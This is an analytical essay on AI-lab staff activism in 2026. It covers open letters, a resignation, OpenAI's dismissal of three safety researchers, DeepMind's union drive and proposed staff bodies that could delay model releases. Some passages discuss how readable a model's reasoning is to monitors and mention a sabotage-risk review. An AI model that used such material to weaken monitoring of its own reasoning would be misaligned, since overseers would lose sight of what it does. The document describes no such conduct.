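Management supported the letter too. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* lists OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, among the signers and quotes Anthropic's endorsement of the petition. Because so many executives signed, the letter was barely a protest. But it gave cautious employees some protection, since a manager could hardly punish them for signing what the chief scientist had signed.

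Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September put more pressure on executives. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives". According to a New York Times report based on interviews with a dozen employees of several developers and republished by The Irish Times, colleagues recognised the argument from their own private messages. One wrote that Coxon had taken "the group chat public".

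OpenAI's decision to admit outside investigators helped to prompt Coxon's resignation from a competitor. Coxon told The Wall Street Journal, according to Hindustan Times, that METR's resulting report on the Hugging Face attack had shocked him, and he resigned days after reading it. Others then spoke up under their own names. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that companies needed to slow down.

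Some employees also urged senior executives to pause development. That week, Altman told an OpenAI staff meeting that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. On Saturday, four days after Coxon resigned, Dario Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace, and Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed with it.

None of them promised to stop alone. The Irish Times reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to list their shares, feared that an agreement between them could break antitrust law, and worried about Chinese competitors. Coxon's resignation may have made executives more willing to talk about slowing down, but these obstacles remained.

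### The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff

Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff two days after Coxon resigned. Its organisers want stronger safeguards and a way for workers to collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". She encouraged people thinking of leaving to consider how they could use their leverage by staying.

This strategy differs from Coxon's. A resignation attracts attention once, while staff who remain can ask every month whether the company has kept its promise. An organiser who has left can also speak publicly without fear of dismissal, although she depends on current employees for information about what is happening inside. For now the coalition is an informal network across several companies, with no right to bargain or to see company information.

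After OpenAI's dismissals in October, Mishkin also suggested, at least half jokingly, that staff at AI developers slow development down. She told them it was a great time to "pace" and recommended a long lunch. A real coordinated go-slow would be a poor choice because it would probably count as an unprotected partial strike.

### Researchers and company policy

OpenAI's political positions may be the best evidence that researchers can influence their employers without a formal organisation. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reported that Brockman had scrapped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees told her they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with legislators. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent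 audits in California.

These researchers are powerful because they are scarce. Pay packages for the most sought-after have reached hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must take safety seriously to keep them. One source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI in Washington, but a White House official praised the company as a partner.

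An OpenAI spokesperson gave a different explanation, saying that internal debate was good but that the company's policy followed what it was seeing in its own technology. People close to the developers also told Curi that executives had adapted to a political backlash. Once some regulation looks inevitable, a company has good reason to support a bill it can help write. The researchers probably sped up the change, but OpenAI might have made it without them.

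This kind of influence belongs to individuals, not to safety staff as a group. A famous scientist whom rivals want to hire can criticise the company's political donations, but a junior researcher who runs tests may have no comparable bargaining power.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. All three had argued for keeping models' written reasoning readable, and by then the argument concerned a product OpenAI had released.

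OpenAI's Astra is a modest version of the looped transformer. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* explains that a model with 100 layers, looped twice, might reason nearly as well as one with 200 while needing less memory. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that Astra's reasoning was substantially harder for people to monitor. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied to critics that the chain of computation behind each piece of text was still less than twice as long as in GPT-4, which dates from 2023.

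During the summer, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that developers avoid less readable designs. Balesni and colleagues wrote a similar one. He says he removed company secrets and had OpenAI's authorisation before discussing it with Greenblatt. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help with it.

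On 1 September the technology publication The Information reported that Astra used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Hindustan Times reports that the security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later OpenAI called them to separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them.

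### The researchers' account

The three report hearing different reasons. Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, which was his job. Balesni says it accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its secrets. Wang says the only reason she heard was that she had accessed an executive's email. OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting work. She says she had asked the company to remove the access, opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes. All three deny leaking anything, and Greenblatt denies being The Information's source.

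In their letter of 8 October to OpenAI's board and safety bodies, they wrote that they had acted within the company's working norms while it was still developing rules for an unprecedented investigation. They added that Balesni had kept his managers informed. They feared that their dismissal had made colleagues afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside assessors, preserve the ability to monitor its models, protect open discussion between its researchers and outsiders, and set clear rules on how staff may work with external organisations.

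The letter was milder than what they posted online. Korbak wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired him for raising concerns about monitoring. Balesni, quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), believed the company had punished the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

### OpenAI's account

OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). In the statement of 9 October, reproduced in The Indian Express (2026), the company's research leaders wrote that an investigation had found clear violations of policies on sensitive information and "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. They denied that OpenAI had ever dismissed anyone, including the three, for raising concerns. They supported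 the letter's call for an industry-wide commitment on monitoring and promised to announce outside assessors within weeks.

OpenAI had serious reasons to worry about leaks of its model designs. Police had recently arrested a man for allegedly bugging its meeting rooms, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Disappearing messages also prevent investigators from checking what someone sent. Korbak replies that using them is ordinary security practice in Silicon Valley. An OpenAI spokeswoman said staff were not approved to use Signal, but its use was not the only reason for the dismissals.

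### What is undisputed, and what has emerged since

Both sides agree that the three were openly critical, that Korbak's job involved contact with METR and that Wang had access to the executive's inbox. They disagree about whether any of the three mishandled sensitive information, and whether OpenAI would have dismissed them if they had been less outspoken.

Later reports have added few facts. OpenAI's spokeswoman said that Wang's access to the inbox was not itself the problem, which leaves it unclear what was. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that the company also spoke of a "pattern of misconduct" without giving details. On 31 October, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to continue the company's pause on its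 models until independent oversight existed. Their letter had no legal force, but from January their party will control the House committees, which can issue subpoenas.

KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that Balesni worried OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. That has not happened so far. METR has since given Greenblatt a permanent job, and in November OpenAI still named METR as one of its assessors. The letter had asked for clearer rules, and OpenAI has supplied some, but they are also more restrictive, limiting which staff some assessors can speak to.

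### Which account is more convincing?

Most outside commentators believe the researchers. Scott Alexander thinks the accusations against them seem false, and thezvi notes that OpenAI's record makes people sceptical of its explanations. Neither has seen the evidence from OpenAI's investigation, and thezvi accepts that the company could have good legal or practical reasons for not publishing it.

The lack of any written explanation counts against OpenAI. A duty to protect employees' privacy might justify its public silence, but Balesni has invited the company to explain its concerns directly to the three. The company may be withholding an explanation because it expects a lawsuit, or because the details would reveal how it traces leaks.

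Hundreds of OpenAI employees had signed "Pacing the Frontier", so criticism alone can't have been enough to get someone dismissed. Korbak and Balesni had voiced criticism and also been in frequent contact with outsiders. Mitchell and Aschenbrenner had similarly criticised their employers and then lost their jobs over how they had handled information. These cases might show that companies use information rules as a pretext for dismissing critics. But a critic who gathers evidence or consults outside experts is also more likely than other employees to break those rules.

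OpenAI could let someone outside management examine the evidence in confidence and publish a conclusion. Its Safety and Security Committee could do this, but Balesni says he had discussed his proposal with a board member, so some directors may be witnesses. An independent arbitrator would be more convincing.

Until then, the dismissals will probably discourage staff whichever account is true. Understanding AI points out that a company that had retaliated would have good reason to deny it, so employees learn little from a denial. A researcher who now wants to show an outside expert a worrying result doesn't know what Korbak and Balesni did wrong and can't be sure of avoiding it. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to talk to third parties.

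### Reading the record

These episodes became public because someone wanted them to, but most disagreements between staff and managers end in a meeting or a private message. Suppose employees at a company raise 100 objections, of which ten become public petitions and four of those succeed. An outsider would see the same 40% success rate whether managers ignored all 90 private objections, for a true rate of 4%, or quietly accepted half of them, for a true rate of 49%.

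Employees' silence is just as hard to interpret. thezvi observed that nobody still at OpenAI had commented on the three dismissals, although more than 700 employees had signed a letter within days of Altman's dismissal in 2023. Those who stayed silent may have been afraid or may have believed the company, and many probably didn't know enough to take a side.

Even where a company did change course, staff were seldom the only people asking for it.

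| Episode | What changed | Other pressure in the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Google let the contract lapse | Public criticism of a contract that earned it little |
| OpenAI, November 2023 | Altman returned and most directors left | Microsoft and other investors wanted him back |
| "Right to Warn", 2024 | OpenAI published a reporting policy | The press had exposed its exit agreements |
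| Coxon's resignation, 2026 | Amodei and Altman endorsed a slower pace | The Hugging Face attack and calls for regulation |
| Political donations, 2026 | Brockman dropped a $25 million gift | A wider political backlash against AI companies |

Timing helps separate the causes in some of these cases. In November 2023 the investors pressed OpenAI's board all weekend without success. The board gave in the day after the staff letter, so the employees very probably changed the outcome. Amodei published his essay four days after Coxon resigned, but he may already have been working on it, and Anthropic's management had endorsed a similar petition in the summer.

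When staff wrote about military contracts in 2026, they were opposing something valuable to their employers and had little support from investors or government. The companies went ahead. None of these public episodes shows safety staff alone making a developer give up a profitable model or contract. They might have done so in private, and managers who gave way would have had little reason to announce it.

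## The union campaign at Google DeepMind

Letters and petitions had failed to keep Google out of classified work for the Pentagon, so in May 2026 some staff at Google DeepMind in London asked the company to recognise two unions. No leading AI developer has recognised a union. The campaign grew out of anger about military contracts much more than out of concern for the independence of safety engineering, but safety staff who want to organise would face many of the same problems.

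### From the weapons pledge to a request for recognition

Unions were organising at Google's British offices before the dispute over weapons. After mass layoffs in 2023, Unite and the technology branch of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) started a joint campaign for recognition across Google UK. Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* cites layoffs, reorganisations, pay and disciplinary procedures, and does not mention military work. The two unions took a case against Google UK to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), the public body that can order recognition. The committee published the outcome in November 2025 as *CAC Outcome*. Six months later, Google UK still had no recognised union.

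Google gave DeepMind's staff a grievance of their own in February 2025, when it dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a WIRED article, dates the union drive from that decision. A year later Sofia Liguori, the research engineer who has since resigned, helped organise a demonstration outside the London office. The banners included "No AI in the kill chain", according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*.

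Staff had tried less confrontational methods before seeking union recognition. A DeepMind software developer, quoted anonymously in The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026), said that managers had ignored two petitions with hundreds of signatures each and given "non-answers" at staff meetings. More than 100 DeepMind employees also signed an internal letter opposing the use of their research or models for weapons development or autonomous targeting, Stan reported in *Google DeepMind workers vote to unionise after classified Pentagon AI deal* (2026).

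The Pentagon agreement lets the US military use Google's models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize* reports that the agreement rules out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without "appropriate human oversight and control", but gives Google no veto over how the government uses the technology. A Google spokeswoman said in April that the company was proud to support national security alongside other AI developers and remained committed to those two limits.

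### Who voted, and on what

CWU members at DeepMind voted 98% in favour of seeking union recognition. Engadget places the vote in April, when a Pentagon deal was reportedly close, while CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) places it in May. The union published no turnout or membership figures, so the percentage doesn't show how many people voted in favour.

Only existing CWU members could take part in the vote, although Stan and others reported it as a vote by DeepMind's UK workforce. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, confirmed that employees in general had not voted. Google told her there had been "no vote to unionize", which was legally correct. In a statutory ballot, everyone in the bargaining unit can vote, an independent organisation counts the votes, and the result binds the employer. The members'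 vote only gave the CWU a mandate to approach management.

In early May John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology workers, wrote to Debbie Weinstein, the head of Google UK. He gave the company ten working days to recognise the CWU and Unite or agree to mediated talks.

### Failed talks and an application

Google refused recognition on 19 May but offered to talk through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service. According to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026), this gave the two sides 20 working days to negotiate, a period they could extend. The unions could ask the Central Arbitration Committee to intervene only after the talks failed.

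The talks produced no agreement. Chadfield told WIRED that management had left the talks to human resources and labour relations staff, who treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind's spokesperson, Tom Hewett, said the company had acted in good faith from the start. Companies normally send labour relations specialists to meetings about union recognition, but these staff almost certainly could not have promised to end a Pentagon contract.

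On 12 November the unions applied to the committee for recognition. That day the organisers emailed all of DeepMind's UK staff, urging them to take part in a ballot the organisers expected in the coming months. The committee still had to decide whether the application was valid and whether the proposed bargaining unit was suitable. On 1 December Steinhorn, who interviewed two of the union's supporters, still described the election as upcoming. Neither she nor Bot Mutiny reports that the committee has accepted the application, ordered a ballot or set a date.

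The DeepMind case could take more than a year. The CWU applied for recognition at an Apple shop in Cambridge on 15 May 2025, and the Central Arbitration Committee's *Recognition Decision* (2026) rejected its claim on 1 June 2026. At the same pace, the DeepMind case would end in late November 2027.

### How many people would the union represent?

Bot Mutiny puts the proposed bargaining unit at roughly 1,000 staff in "product-focused" roles, while Steinhorn writes that the union would negotiate for 1,200. The lower figure is more reliable because it comes from WIRED, which saw the application, and it fits the CWU's own "over 1,000". Steinhorn also gives 1,200 as the size of the whole London office, so her figure may include people outside the proposed unit. The size of the unit could still change, because the committee can alter it if Google objects.

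Steinhorn reports that the union will win if more people vote for it than against it, and that its supporters hope for a turnout above 50%. Among 1,000 staff, the union would need 251 votes if 501 people voted and 467 if 932 voted.

Those 932 voters would match the 93.2% turnout at the video game company Rockstar Games, whose British staff voted on union recognition in November 2026. They rejected it by 1,163 votes to 381, according to GamesRadar+'s *Following GTA 6 release, Rockstar workers vote against union recognition deal*. Rockstar had no comparable dispute over military work, so its result is a poor predictor of DeepMind's. But it shows that an active union can fall far short of a majority when nearly all staff vote.

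### What Google would have to negotiate

Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* lists four demands. Google could refuse to bargain over any of them even if the union won the ballot, because compulsory bargaining in Britain covers only pay, hours and holidays.

| Demand | Must Google bargain over it after a statutory win? | How staff might still get it |
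|---|---|---|
| End the use of Google's AI by the US and Israeli militaries | No | Publicity, resignations or other pressure; a strike for this purpose would be legally risky |
| Restore the pledge on weapons and surveillance | No | A voluntary promise, ideally with limits on how Google can change it |
| Create an independent ethics oversight body | No | A voluntary agreement on its members, powers and access to information |
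| Let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds | No | A voluntary agreement written into employment contracts, possibly after a lawful strike |

Management has made this argument to staff, according to Steinhorn's sources. The unions also accept the legal limit in their own material. Unite's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*, written for the wider campaign, asks employees to support bargaining over "Pay, Hours & Holidays". Recognition would therefore give the unions a right to negotiate over the kind of issue that started the campaign across Google UK, but not over the military contracts that brought many DeepMind staff into it.

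Google and the unions can agree to bargain over more. The right to refuse work is the most realistic of the four demands, since it concerns what Google can require of its own employees. Google could grant it and keep the Pentagon contract by giving the work to someone else. British courts don't usually enforce collective agreements, but an employee can enforce a term that has become part of her own contract. A right to refuse work would suit an employment contract much better than a promise about Google's customers would.

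Recognition would still help with the other demands. The union's representatives would get paid time off for their duties, and Google would have to meet them regularly about pay. They could raise military work at those meetings, although managers could decline to discuss it. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff might regain influence through a seat in ethics or deployment reviews, or even on the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, though Google would have to consent to any of these.

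### The proposed research strike

The organisers' answer to this legal weakness is a "research strike". Computer Weekly describes it as refusing work that staff expect to significantly improve core products, such as Google's Gemini assistant. The developer who spoke to The National said members would discuss it if Google ignored them in negotiations.

A research strike would slow work on the next Gemini model, but customers could keep using the current one. Google would lose little revenue at first, though it could fall behind OpenAI and Anthropic. The damage would grow each week, whereas the 2000 strike at Boeing cut deliveries almost immediately. The delay to Gemini would depend partly on whether DeepMind's staff in other countries joined the strike or took over the strikers' work.

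British staff can strike without a recognised union, but the dispute must be mainly about their own employment. A strike for the right to refuse military projects would therefore be legally safer than one to make Google cancel its contracts, because Google could ask a court to block a strike over contracts. Even if a research strike were lawful, Google might refuse to pay staff who did only part of their jobs, and American colleagues who joined would risk dismissal.

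No published account describes a research strike that has taken place. Liguori came closest with what she called a personal sick-out, using sick leave and holiday to stop working from the day after Google announced the Pentagon contract. After resigning, she said staff should have gone on strike in 2026, though she also told Steinhorn that she wasn't saying they were close to striking.

Staff disagree about how much leverage they have. Steinhorn's sources believe DeepMind is very worried about losing researchers and note that it has had no layoffs for years. Nolan's sources think layoffs and cost-cutting across the technology industry have weakened employees' position since Project Maven. Both could be right, since a company may fear losing its best researchers even when most other staff have fewer job options.

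### Google's position and the staff who disagree

Google says it respects employees' right to decide whether to join a union and has listened to both supporters and opponents of one. When it refused recognition in May, it said the unions had asked to bargain over pay, hours and holiday, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). Google avoided the argument over weapons in that statement, but it accurately described what the unions could legally claim.

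Steinhorn's sources say managers at first called unions undemocratic but became more cautious after Liguori publicised their contracts' lifelong ban on criticism. The sources are anonymous union supporters, and the article's publisher, The Worker Agency, is not neutral.

Even less is known about the staff who oppose the union. Google's statement confirms that they exist, but the main reports of the campaign don't quote any. Some may support military work, and others may want Google to give it up but doubt that a union can achieve this. At Rockstar, a senior manager attributed the result to support for direct relationships between staff and the company. Some DeepMind employees may feel the same, particularly if they already have good access to senior researchers. The ballot would at least show how many opponents there are.

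### Other unions at Google and Meta

American staff at Google chose to organise without seeking recognition first. The Alphabet Workers Union started in January 2021 with just over 200 members in the US and Canada, according to Reuters' *Google workers form small union, eyeing more protests over working conditions*. The union had far too few members to force Alphabet to bargain, but its founders hoped to protect members from retaliation and use their dues to hire staff for campaigns.

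Bloomberg Government's *Why Google Workers Are Looking for That ‘Union’ Label* (2021) described it as understandable that Google workers might avoid petitioning for formal union representation. Workers in the information industry had filed only 247 such petitions in five years, compared with about 1,800 a year across all industries, and unions had won only about half of them. A union without recognition can also take up any subject its members care about. Members of the Alphabet Workers Union held rallies for job protections in July 2026, but Alphabet still has no company-wide duty to bargain with them.

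In Britain, Prospect is at an earlier stage than the CWU and Unite. Its access agreements with Meta (reached in September 2026) and Google (announced on 2 November) let it recruit but not negotiate. UA.News reports in *Google to grant union access to 7,000 employees* that the Google agreement does not cover DeepMind, and it expects a separate arrangement there. Google has more than 7,000 staff in the UK, according to Stan's *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (2026), and Prospect hopes to recruit enough of them to seek recognition. It wants a say over pay, flexible working and how Google introduces AI at work. Employers that keep refusing unions access can now be fined up to £500,000. That is a small sum for Google or Meta, but a public fight would be awkward for them.

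### What safety staff could use

The DeepMind campaign does not ask for direct protections for safety engineering, such as guaranteed computing power for tests or a right to delay a launch. Liguori told Democracy Now! that the danger lay in human decisions to deploy AI without clear limits. In her view, worrying about "rogue" models lets company leaders avoid responsibility for those decisions. Many safety researchers study those models, so they and the campaigners would have to agree on which problem to prioritize.

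They could still share some demands. An ethics body might review dangerous capabilities as well as military contracts, if it had members who understood the technology and could see the test results. A right to refuse work on moral grounds might protect an engineer who won't help train a model whose reasoning people can't monitor. The wording would need to cover safety explicitly, because a manager could otherwise call her objection a technical disagreement. If the company gave the task to a colleague, the right would protect her more than the public.

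Safety staff would find the research strike harder to copy on their own. If a developer's testers stopped work, managers might launch with fewer tests, unless a law or the company's own safety framework prevented it. Safety staff would need the engineers who improve the product to stop work with them, and those engineers may care more about Gaza or their pay than about a missed safety test.

The organisers hope that UK staff at OpenAI and Anthropic will follow their example. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that American researchers seemed more worried about AI's threat to humanity than about military contracts, and that this might be enough for them to start their own union movement. A union victory at DeepMind might not give safety researchers a representative, because the bargaining unit is reportedly "product-focused" and may not include them.

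## A professional section, an elected council and a union compared

Safety researchers who aren't covered by their company's union could still form a professional section or run for an elected staff council. A union, a section and a council would give them different powers, which are easiest to compare in a hypothetical dispute about a release.

### A release in ten days

A developer in California plans to release a model in ten days. In its published safety framework, the company promised to test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The safety team ran those tests six weeks ago on an earlier version, which scored well below the company's danger threshold. Since then, engineers have trained the model to use laboratory software. The team wants to repeat the tests, which would take 18 days and delay the release by eight days.

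The product managers have a reasonable case. They point to the earlier results and to a rival's launch next week, and the framework doesn't say which version staff must test. A delay would cost the company $5 million a day, or $40 million in all.

Suppose releasing a model with a problem the tests would have caught would cause $4 billion of harm. The delay is then worthwhile for society if the chance of such a problem is above 1%. But if the company would pay for only a tenth of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, waiting saves it money only if the chance is above 10%. Between 1% and 10%, managers who consider only the company's finances will release a model that outsiders would want them to hold back. A staff body can do the most good in that range, provided its members care about more than those finances.

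### With a professional section

The section's members are the 100 or so people who design and run safety tests. Any of them can alert the section's elected chair, who can read the full results the same day. The chair and two other officers can then delay the release for up to 14 days. Their authority comes from a charter that the company has signed and written into its safety framework.

Product managers can't lift the delay. The chief executive can, but must send written reasons to the section and to the board's safety committee, which has 48 hours to reinstate the delay. If the committee agrees with the chief executive, the company releases the model on schedule. The officers' objection stays on record, and under the charter they can send it to the company's outside assessor.

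If the repeated tests find nothing, the company has lost $40 million and the officers have lost some credibility. The officers should therefore be selective, but not too afraid of false alarms. A hundred such delays would cost $4 billion and would break even if one of them prevented the harm.

### With an elected staff council

Here all 4,000 employees elect a council of 15. Glass.ai estimates that safety staff make up a little over 3% of the workforce at the leading developers, so their proportional share would be about half a seat. The safety team therefore takes its concern to a council member who works on data centres, and she calls an emergency meeting.

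The council has a consultation agreement with the company. Managers must show it a summary of the tests, hear its view and reply in writing before the release. They can do all of this in ten days and still launch on time. The council can delay the release only if the company has agreed to seek its consent, and even German works councils have no right to delay a product release.

If management goes ahead anyway, every employee can read its reply, and a manager may find it awkward to explain to 4,000 colleagues why eight days was too long to wait. If management gives way and the alarm proves false, the delay costs shareholders money, and engineers who worked weekends to meet the date may vote the council's members out. Until something goes badly wrong, members therefore risk more by raising a false alarm than by missing a danger.

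### With a union

The company has no duty to tell a union about a release, so the union learns of the dispute from a member. She can safely tell its officials about the deadline and staffing, but probably not about the test results.

The union has no authority to delay the release either. A strike would be legally risky because the release is a product decision, and the union has probably agreed not to strike while its contract is in force. But if the contract already says that nobody has to sign a safety report they believe is incomplete, the three researchers responsible can refuse to sign. Managers must then find someone else who is qualified, which could take an afternoon or a month. If managers order the team to do 18 days' work in ten, the union can file a grievance over hours, but an arbitrator would probably hear it after the launch.

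The union becomes more useful once management has overruled the researchers. If the company tries to dismiss the three researchers who refused, it has to show an arbitrator that it had a good reason. If their refusal delays the launch over a false alarm, the company loses money. In a strike, union members would lose pay too.

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander writes that he expects AI staff to do without formal union recognition, partly because recognition would restrict a union's freedom to campaign on matters outside the workplace. An unrecognised union could protest more freely about the missing tests, but it would have no contract to protect the three researchers.

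Only the section has a standing power to delay this release, though the chief executive can lift the delay if the board's committee doesn't object. A union could make the section more durable by negotiating protection against dismissal for its officers.

### Published proposals

Most published proposals would give the board better information without changing who has the power to delay a release. *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes a team that would continually assess how well a developer manages risk. The team would report directly to the board, and executives could not interfere with its work. Schuett argued for this partly because many directors work part-time and depend on what executives tell them. A head of research whose career would benefit from a launch might play down the danger. The auditors would tell directors how far they could trust what they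 heard from executives. If anyone refused the auditors a document or a meeting, they could report the refusal to the board.

Schuett also wanted the auditors to be a contact for whistleblowers. They would be independent of management but inside the company, so an employee could show them a dangerous result without breaching confidentiality. He suggested starting with a head and two full-time staff. In a survey he cited, 86% of 51 experts agreed that developers should have such a team. He acknowledged that the evidence was weak because studies in other industries had measured things like fraud and financial performance. He also expected the auditors to annoy senior researchers and delay some releases.

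*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) suggests that internal auditors could examine the model itself, the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring) or the way the company makes decisions. Checking decision-making is cheapest and the findings stay valid longest, but auditors can approve sound procedures while the technology fails. The credit agency Equifax had documented its security policies before its 2017 data breach, but had not patched a known weakness.

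In the invented case, an audit of decision-making might have shown months earlier that the framework didn't say which version to test. It could not have settled the dispute in time, because even the rapid reviews that Gomez and colleagues describe take six to eight weeks. Staff also could not vote out a timid auditor, because auditors are appointed.

Other proposals would give staff a direct say. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a commentary by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, suggests that researchers press for an elected representative on the board and for works councils that advise executives. He argues that staff know the technology best, hear more criticism than their leaders do and have less pride at stake in changing their minds. He also tells employees who worry about slowing their company down that companies can build faster when they share power in a structured way. That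 may be true of ordinary decisions, but it is a weak answer when the purpose of a staff body is to hold back a release.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* recommends worker-run committees with members ranging from elite engineers to support staff. It also points to Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotech company that created employee shares with ten times the usual voting rights when it went public in 2021. But *Shared Code* warns that employees may lack the information they need, and may not act in the public interest when a small elite stands to make a lot of money. Shares like Ginkgo's would give AI staff more power without removing that conflict. Two other ideas in the proposal deal with it better: expert juries that could score how serious a test result is, and a "golden share" that could let an outside organisation block certain breaches of the company's mission.

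Some employees have asked for something like a council. A letter published by Amazon Employees for Climate Justice and signed by 1,235 staff demands working groups of non-managers with a real say over whether and how their departments use AI, and over layoffs linked to it. Leaving managers out would stop them from dominating the groups. In a safety body, the same rule would exclude research leads, who may understand the tests best.

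The law professors Fan and Nguyen propose amending corporate law to require a board-level safety committee at AI startups. Any staff body could then appeal to a committee that executives could not abolish.

### Model rules

The section needs a clear test of membership, or managers could remove a critic from it by changing her job title. It could admit anyone who spends at least half their time on safety work, including people on product teams, and let an outside expert decide disputed cases. Members would elect five officers by secret ballot to two-year terms, with a limit of two terms each. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. At that rate, an officer would see six or seven releases in a term.

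Everyone except senior executives could vote for the council, whose members would also serve two-year terms. Two seats would be reserved for safety staff. The union's members would elect representatives under the union's own rules, ideally including at least one from the safety teams.

The three bodies need different levels of access to confidential test results. The section's officers should see everything about the tests. Two council members who have signed confidentiality agreements could read the full results and summarize them for the rest of the council. Union officials mostly need to know how many people were assigned to the tests, how long they had and whether they finished.

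A protected budget for the section means computing power, and the charter should define it more clearly than OpenAI defined its promise to the Superalignment team. The charter could guarantee, for example, 5% of the computing power the company used in the previous quarter, a figure checked by an outside assessor. The council needs paid time for its members and money to hire an adviser of its choice. The union should fund itself from its members' dues.

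When executives overrule the professional section, the elected council or the union, they should name the person who decided, give the evidence and say what finding would have changed the decision, so that staff can test that claim later. They should send their reasons to the board within a day.

The officers of each body should also be able to contact directors directly. Lawfare describes an earlier arrangement at OpenAI in which the Preparedness team could send an urgent finding to the chair of the Safety Advisory Group. The group then decided whether to pass the case to the company's leaders and the board, so it could keep a concern from reaching the directors. If the board doesn't act, the officers should be free to go to a named outside assessor and to any regulator the law allows. Neither the company nor the staff should be able to change the rules alone.

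### Capture by management or by one faction

Managers can weaken a staff body without abolishing it. They might promote its most cooperative officers, give its critics dull work or swamp it with documents. The charter can make this harder by requiring the board's safety committee to approve any dismissal, transfer or pay cut for an officer during her term and for a year afterwards. But it can't stop an officer from going along with managers in the hope of a better job. Regular elections offer some protection, because members will notice if their chair never objects to anything.

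Elections create the opposite danger, that an organised minority could take control. Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns* (2026) reports that researchers and executives are divided over whether to keep developing the most advanced models, and that some researchers want to pause training. Those who want a pause have every right to stand for office, and they may be well organised. According to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), some AI workers joked that they had lost count of the private chats about safety they belonged to. If only 40 of a section's 100 members vote, 21 can choose every officer under a winner-takes-all system. Those officers could then try to bring about a pause by demanding one more test before every release.

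Proportional voting would give staff with other views some seats. The charter should also tie each delay to a named test with an end date, and forbid a second delay on the same grounds without new evidence. Staff who want a general pause could still argue for one through a union or a petition, without using powers that colleagues gave them for checking tests.

### Leaks

The results in the invented case might reveal how to make a weapon, and details of the model's design could help a rival, so every extra reader adds some risk. Gomez and colleagues suggest keeping the most sensitive material with the company's own auditors, or even only with the head auditor, while outside specialists work from checked answers to detailed questions. METR largely used this method to review Anthropic's report on sabotage risk. A staff body could do the same, but outsiders would then rely on the honesty of the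 few people who had read the originals.

The company's search for leaks can also frighten people away from the staff body. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander writes that companies check how often each employee opened a leaked document, since someone agonising over whether to blow the whistle probably rereads it. The section's officers should therefore read the full results before every release, whether or not anyone has complained, so that an access log showing they opened a file doesn't expose an employee who complained. The company should also tell staff in writing what they may send to whom. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed asked for clear rules on working with outside organisations.

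### Staff who own shares

If the developer is worth $400 billion, the eight-day delay would cost a researcher with $3 million of unvested equity only about $300. But if the delay comes just before a stock market listing and makes investors suspect a deeper problem, a 5% fall in its value would cost her $150,000.

Officers who own shares can't just stand aside from decisions that affect the share price, because nearly everyone at the company owns some. The company could instead pay officers a fixed sum in cash for any shares due to vest during their term. This would reduce the conflict of interest but not remove it, because officers would keep the shares they already had. The conflict is harder to address for council members, because the employees who elect them own shares too.

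### Emergencies

If the section could delay every change to a model, it could keep a dangerous version in use. Engineers might have a fix ready on a Sunday night for a released model that is giving out dangerous instructions, but struggle to reach the five officers. The charter should therefore let the section delay only new models and new abilities. Managers could withdraw a model or tighten its safeguards at once and explain why within three days. For doubtful cases, one officer should always be on call and have the power to approve a change alone. Managers might label an ordinary upgrade a fix, so the section should review fixes afterwards and report any abuse to the board.

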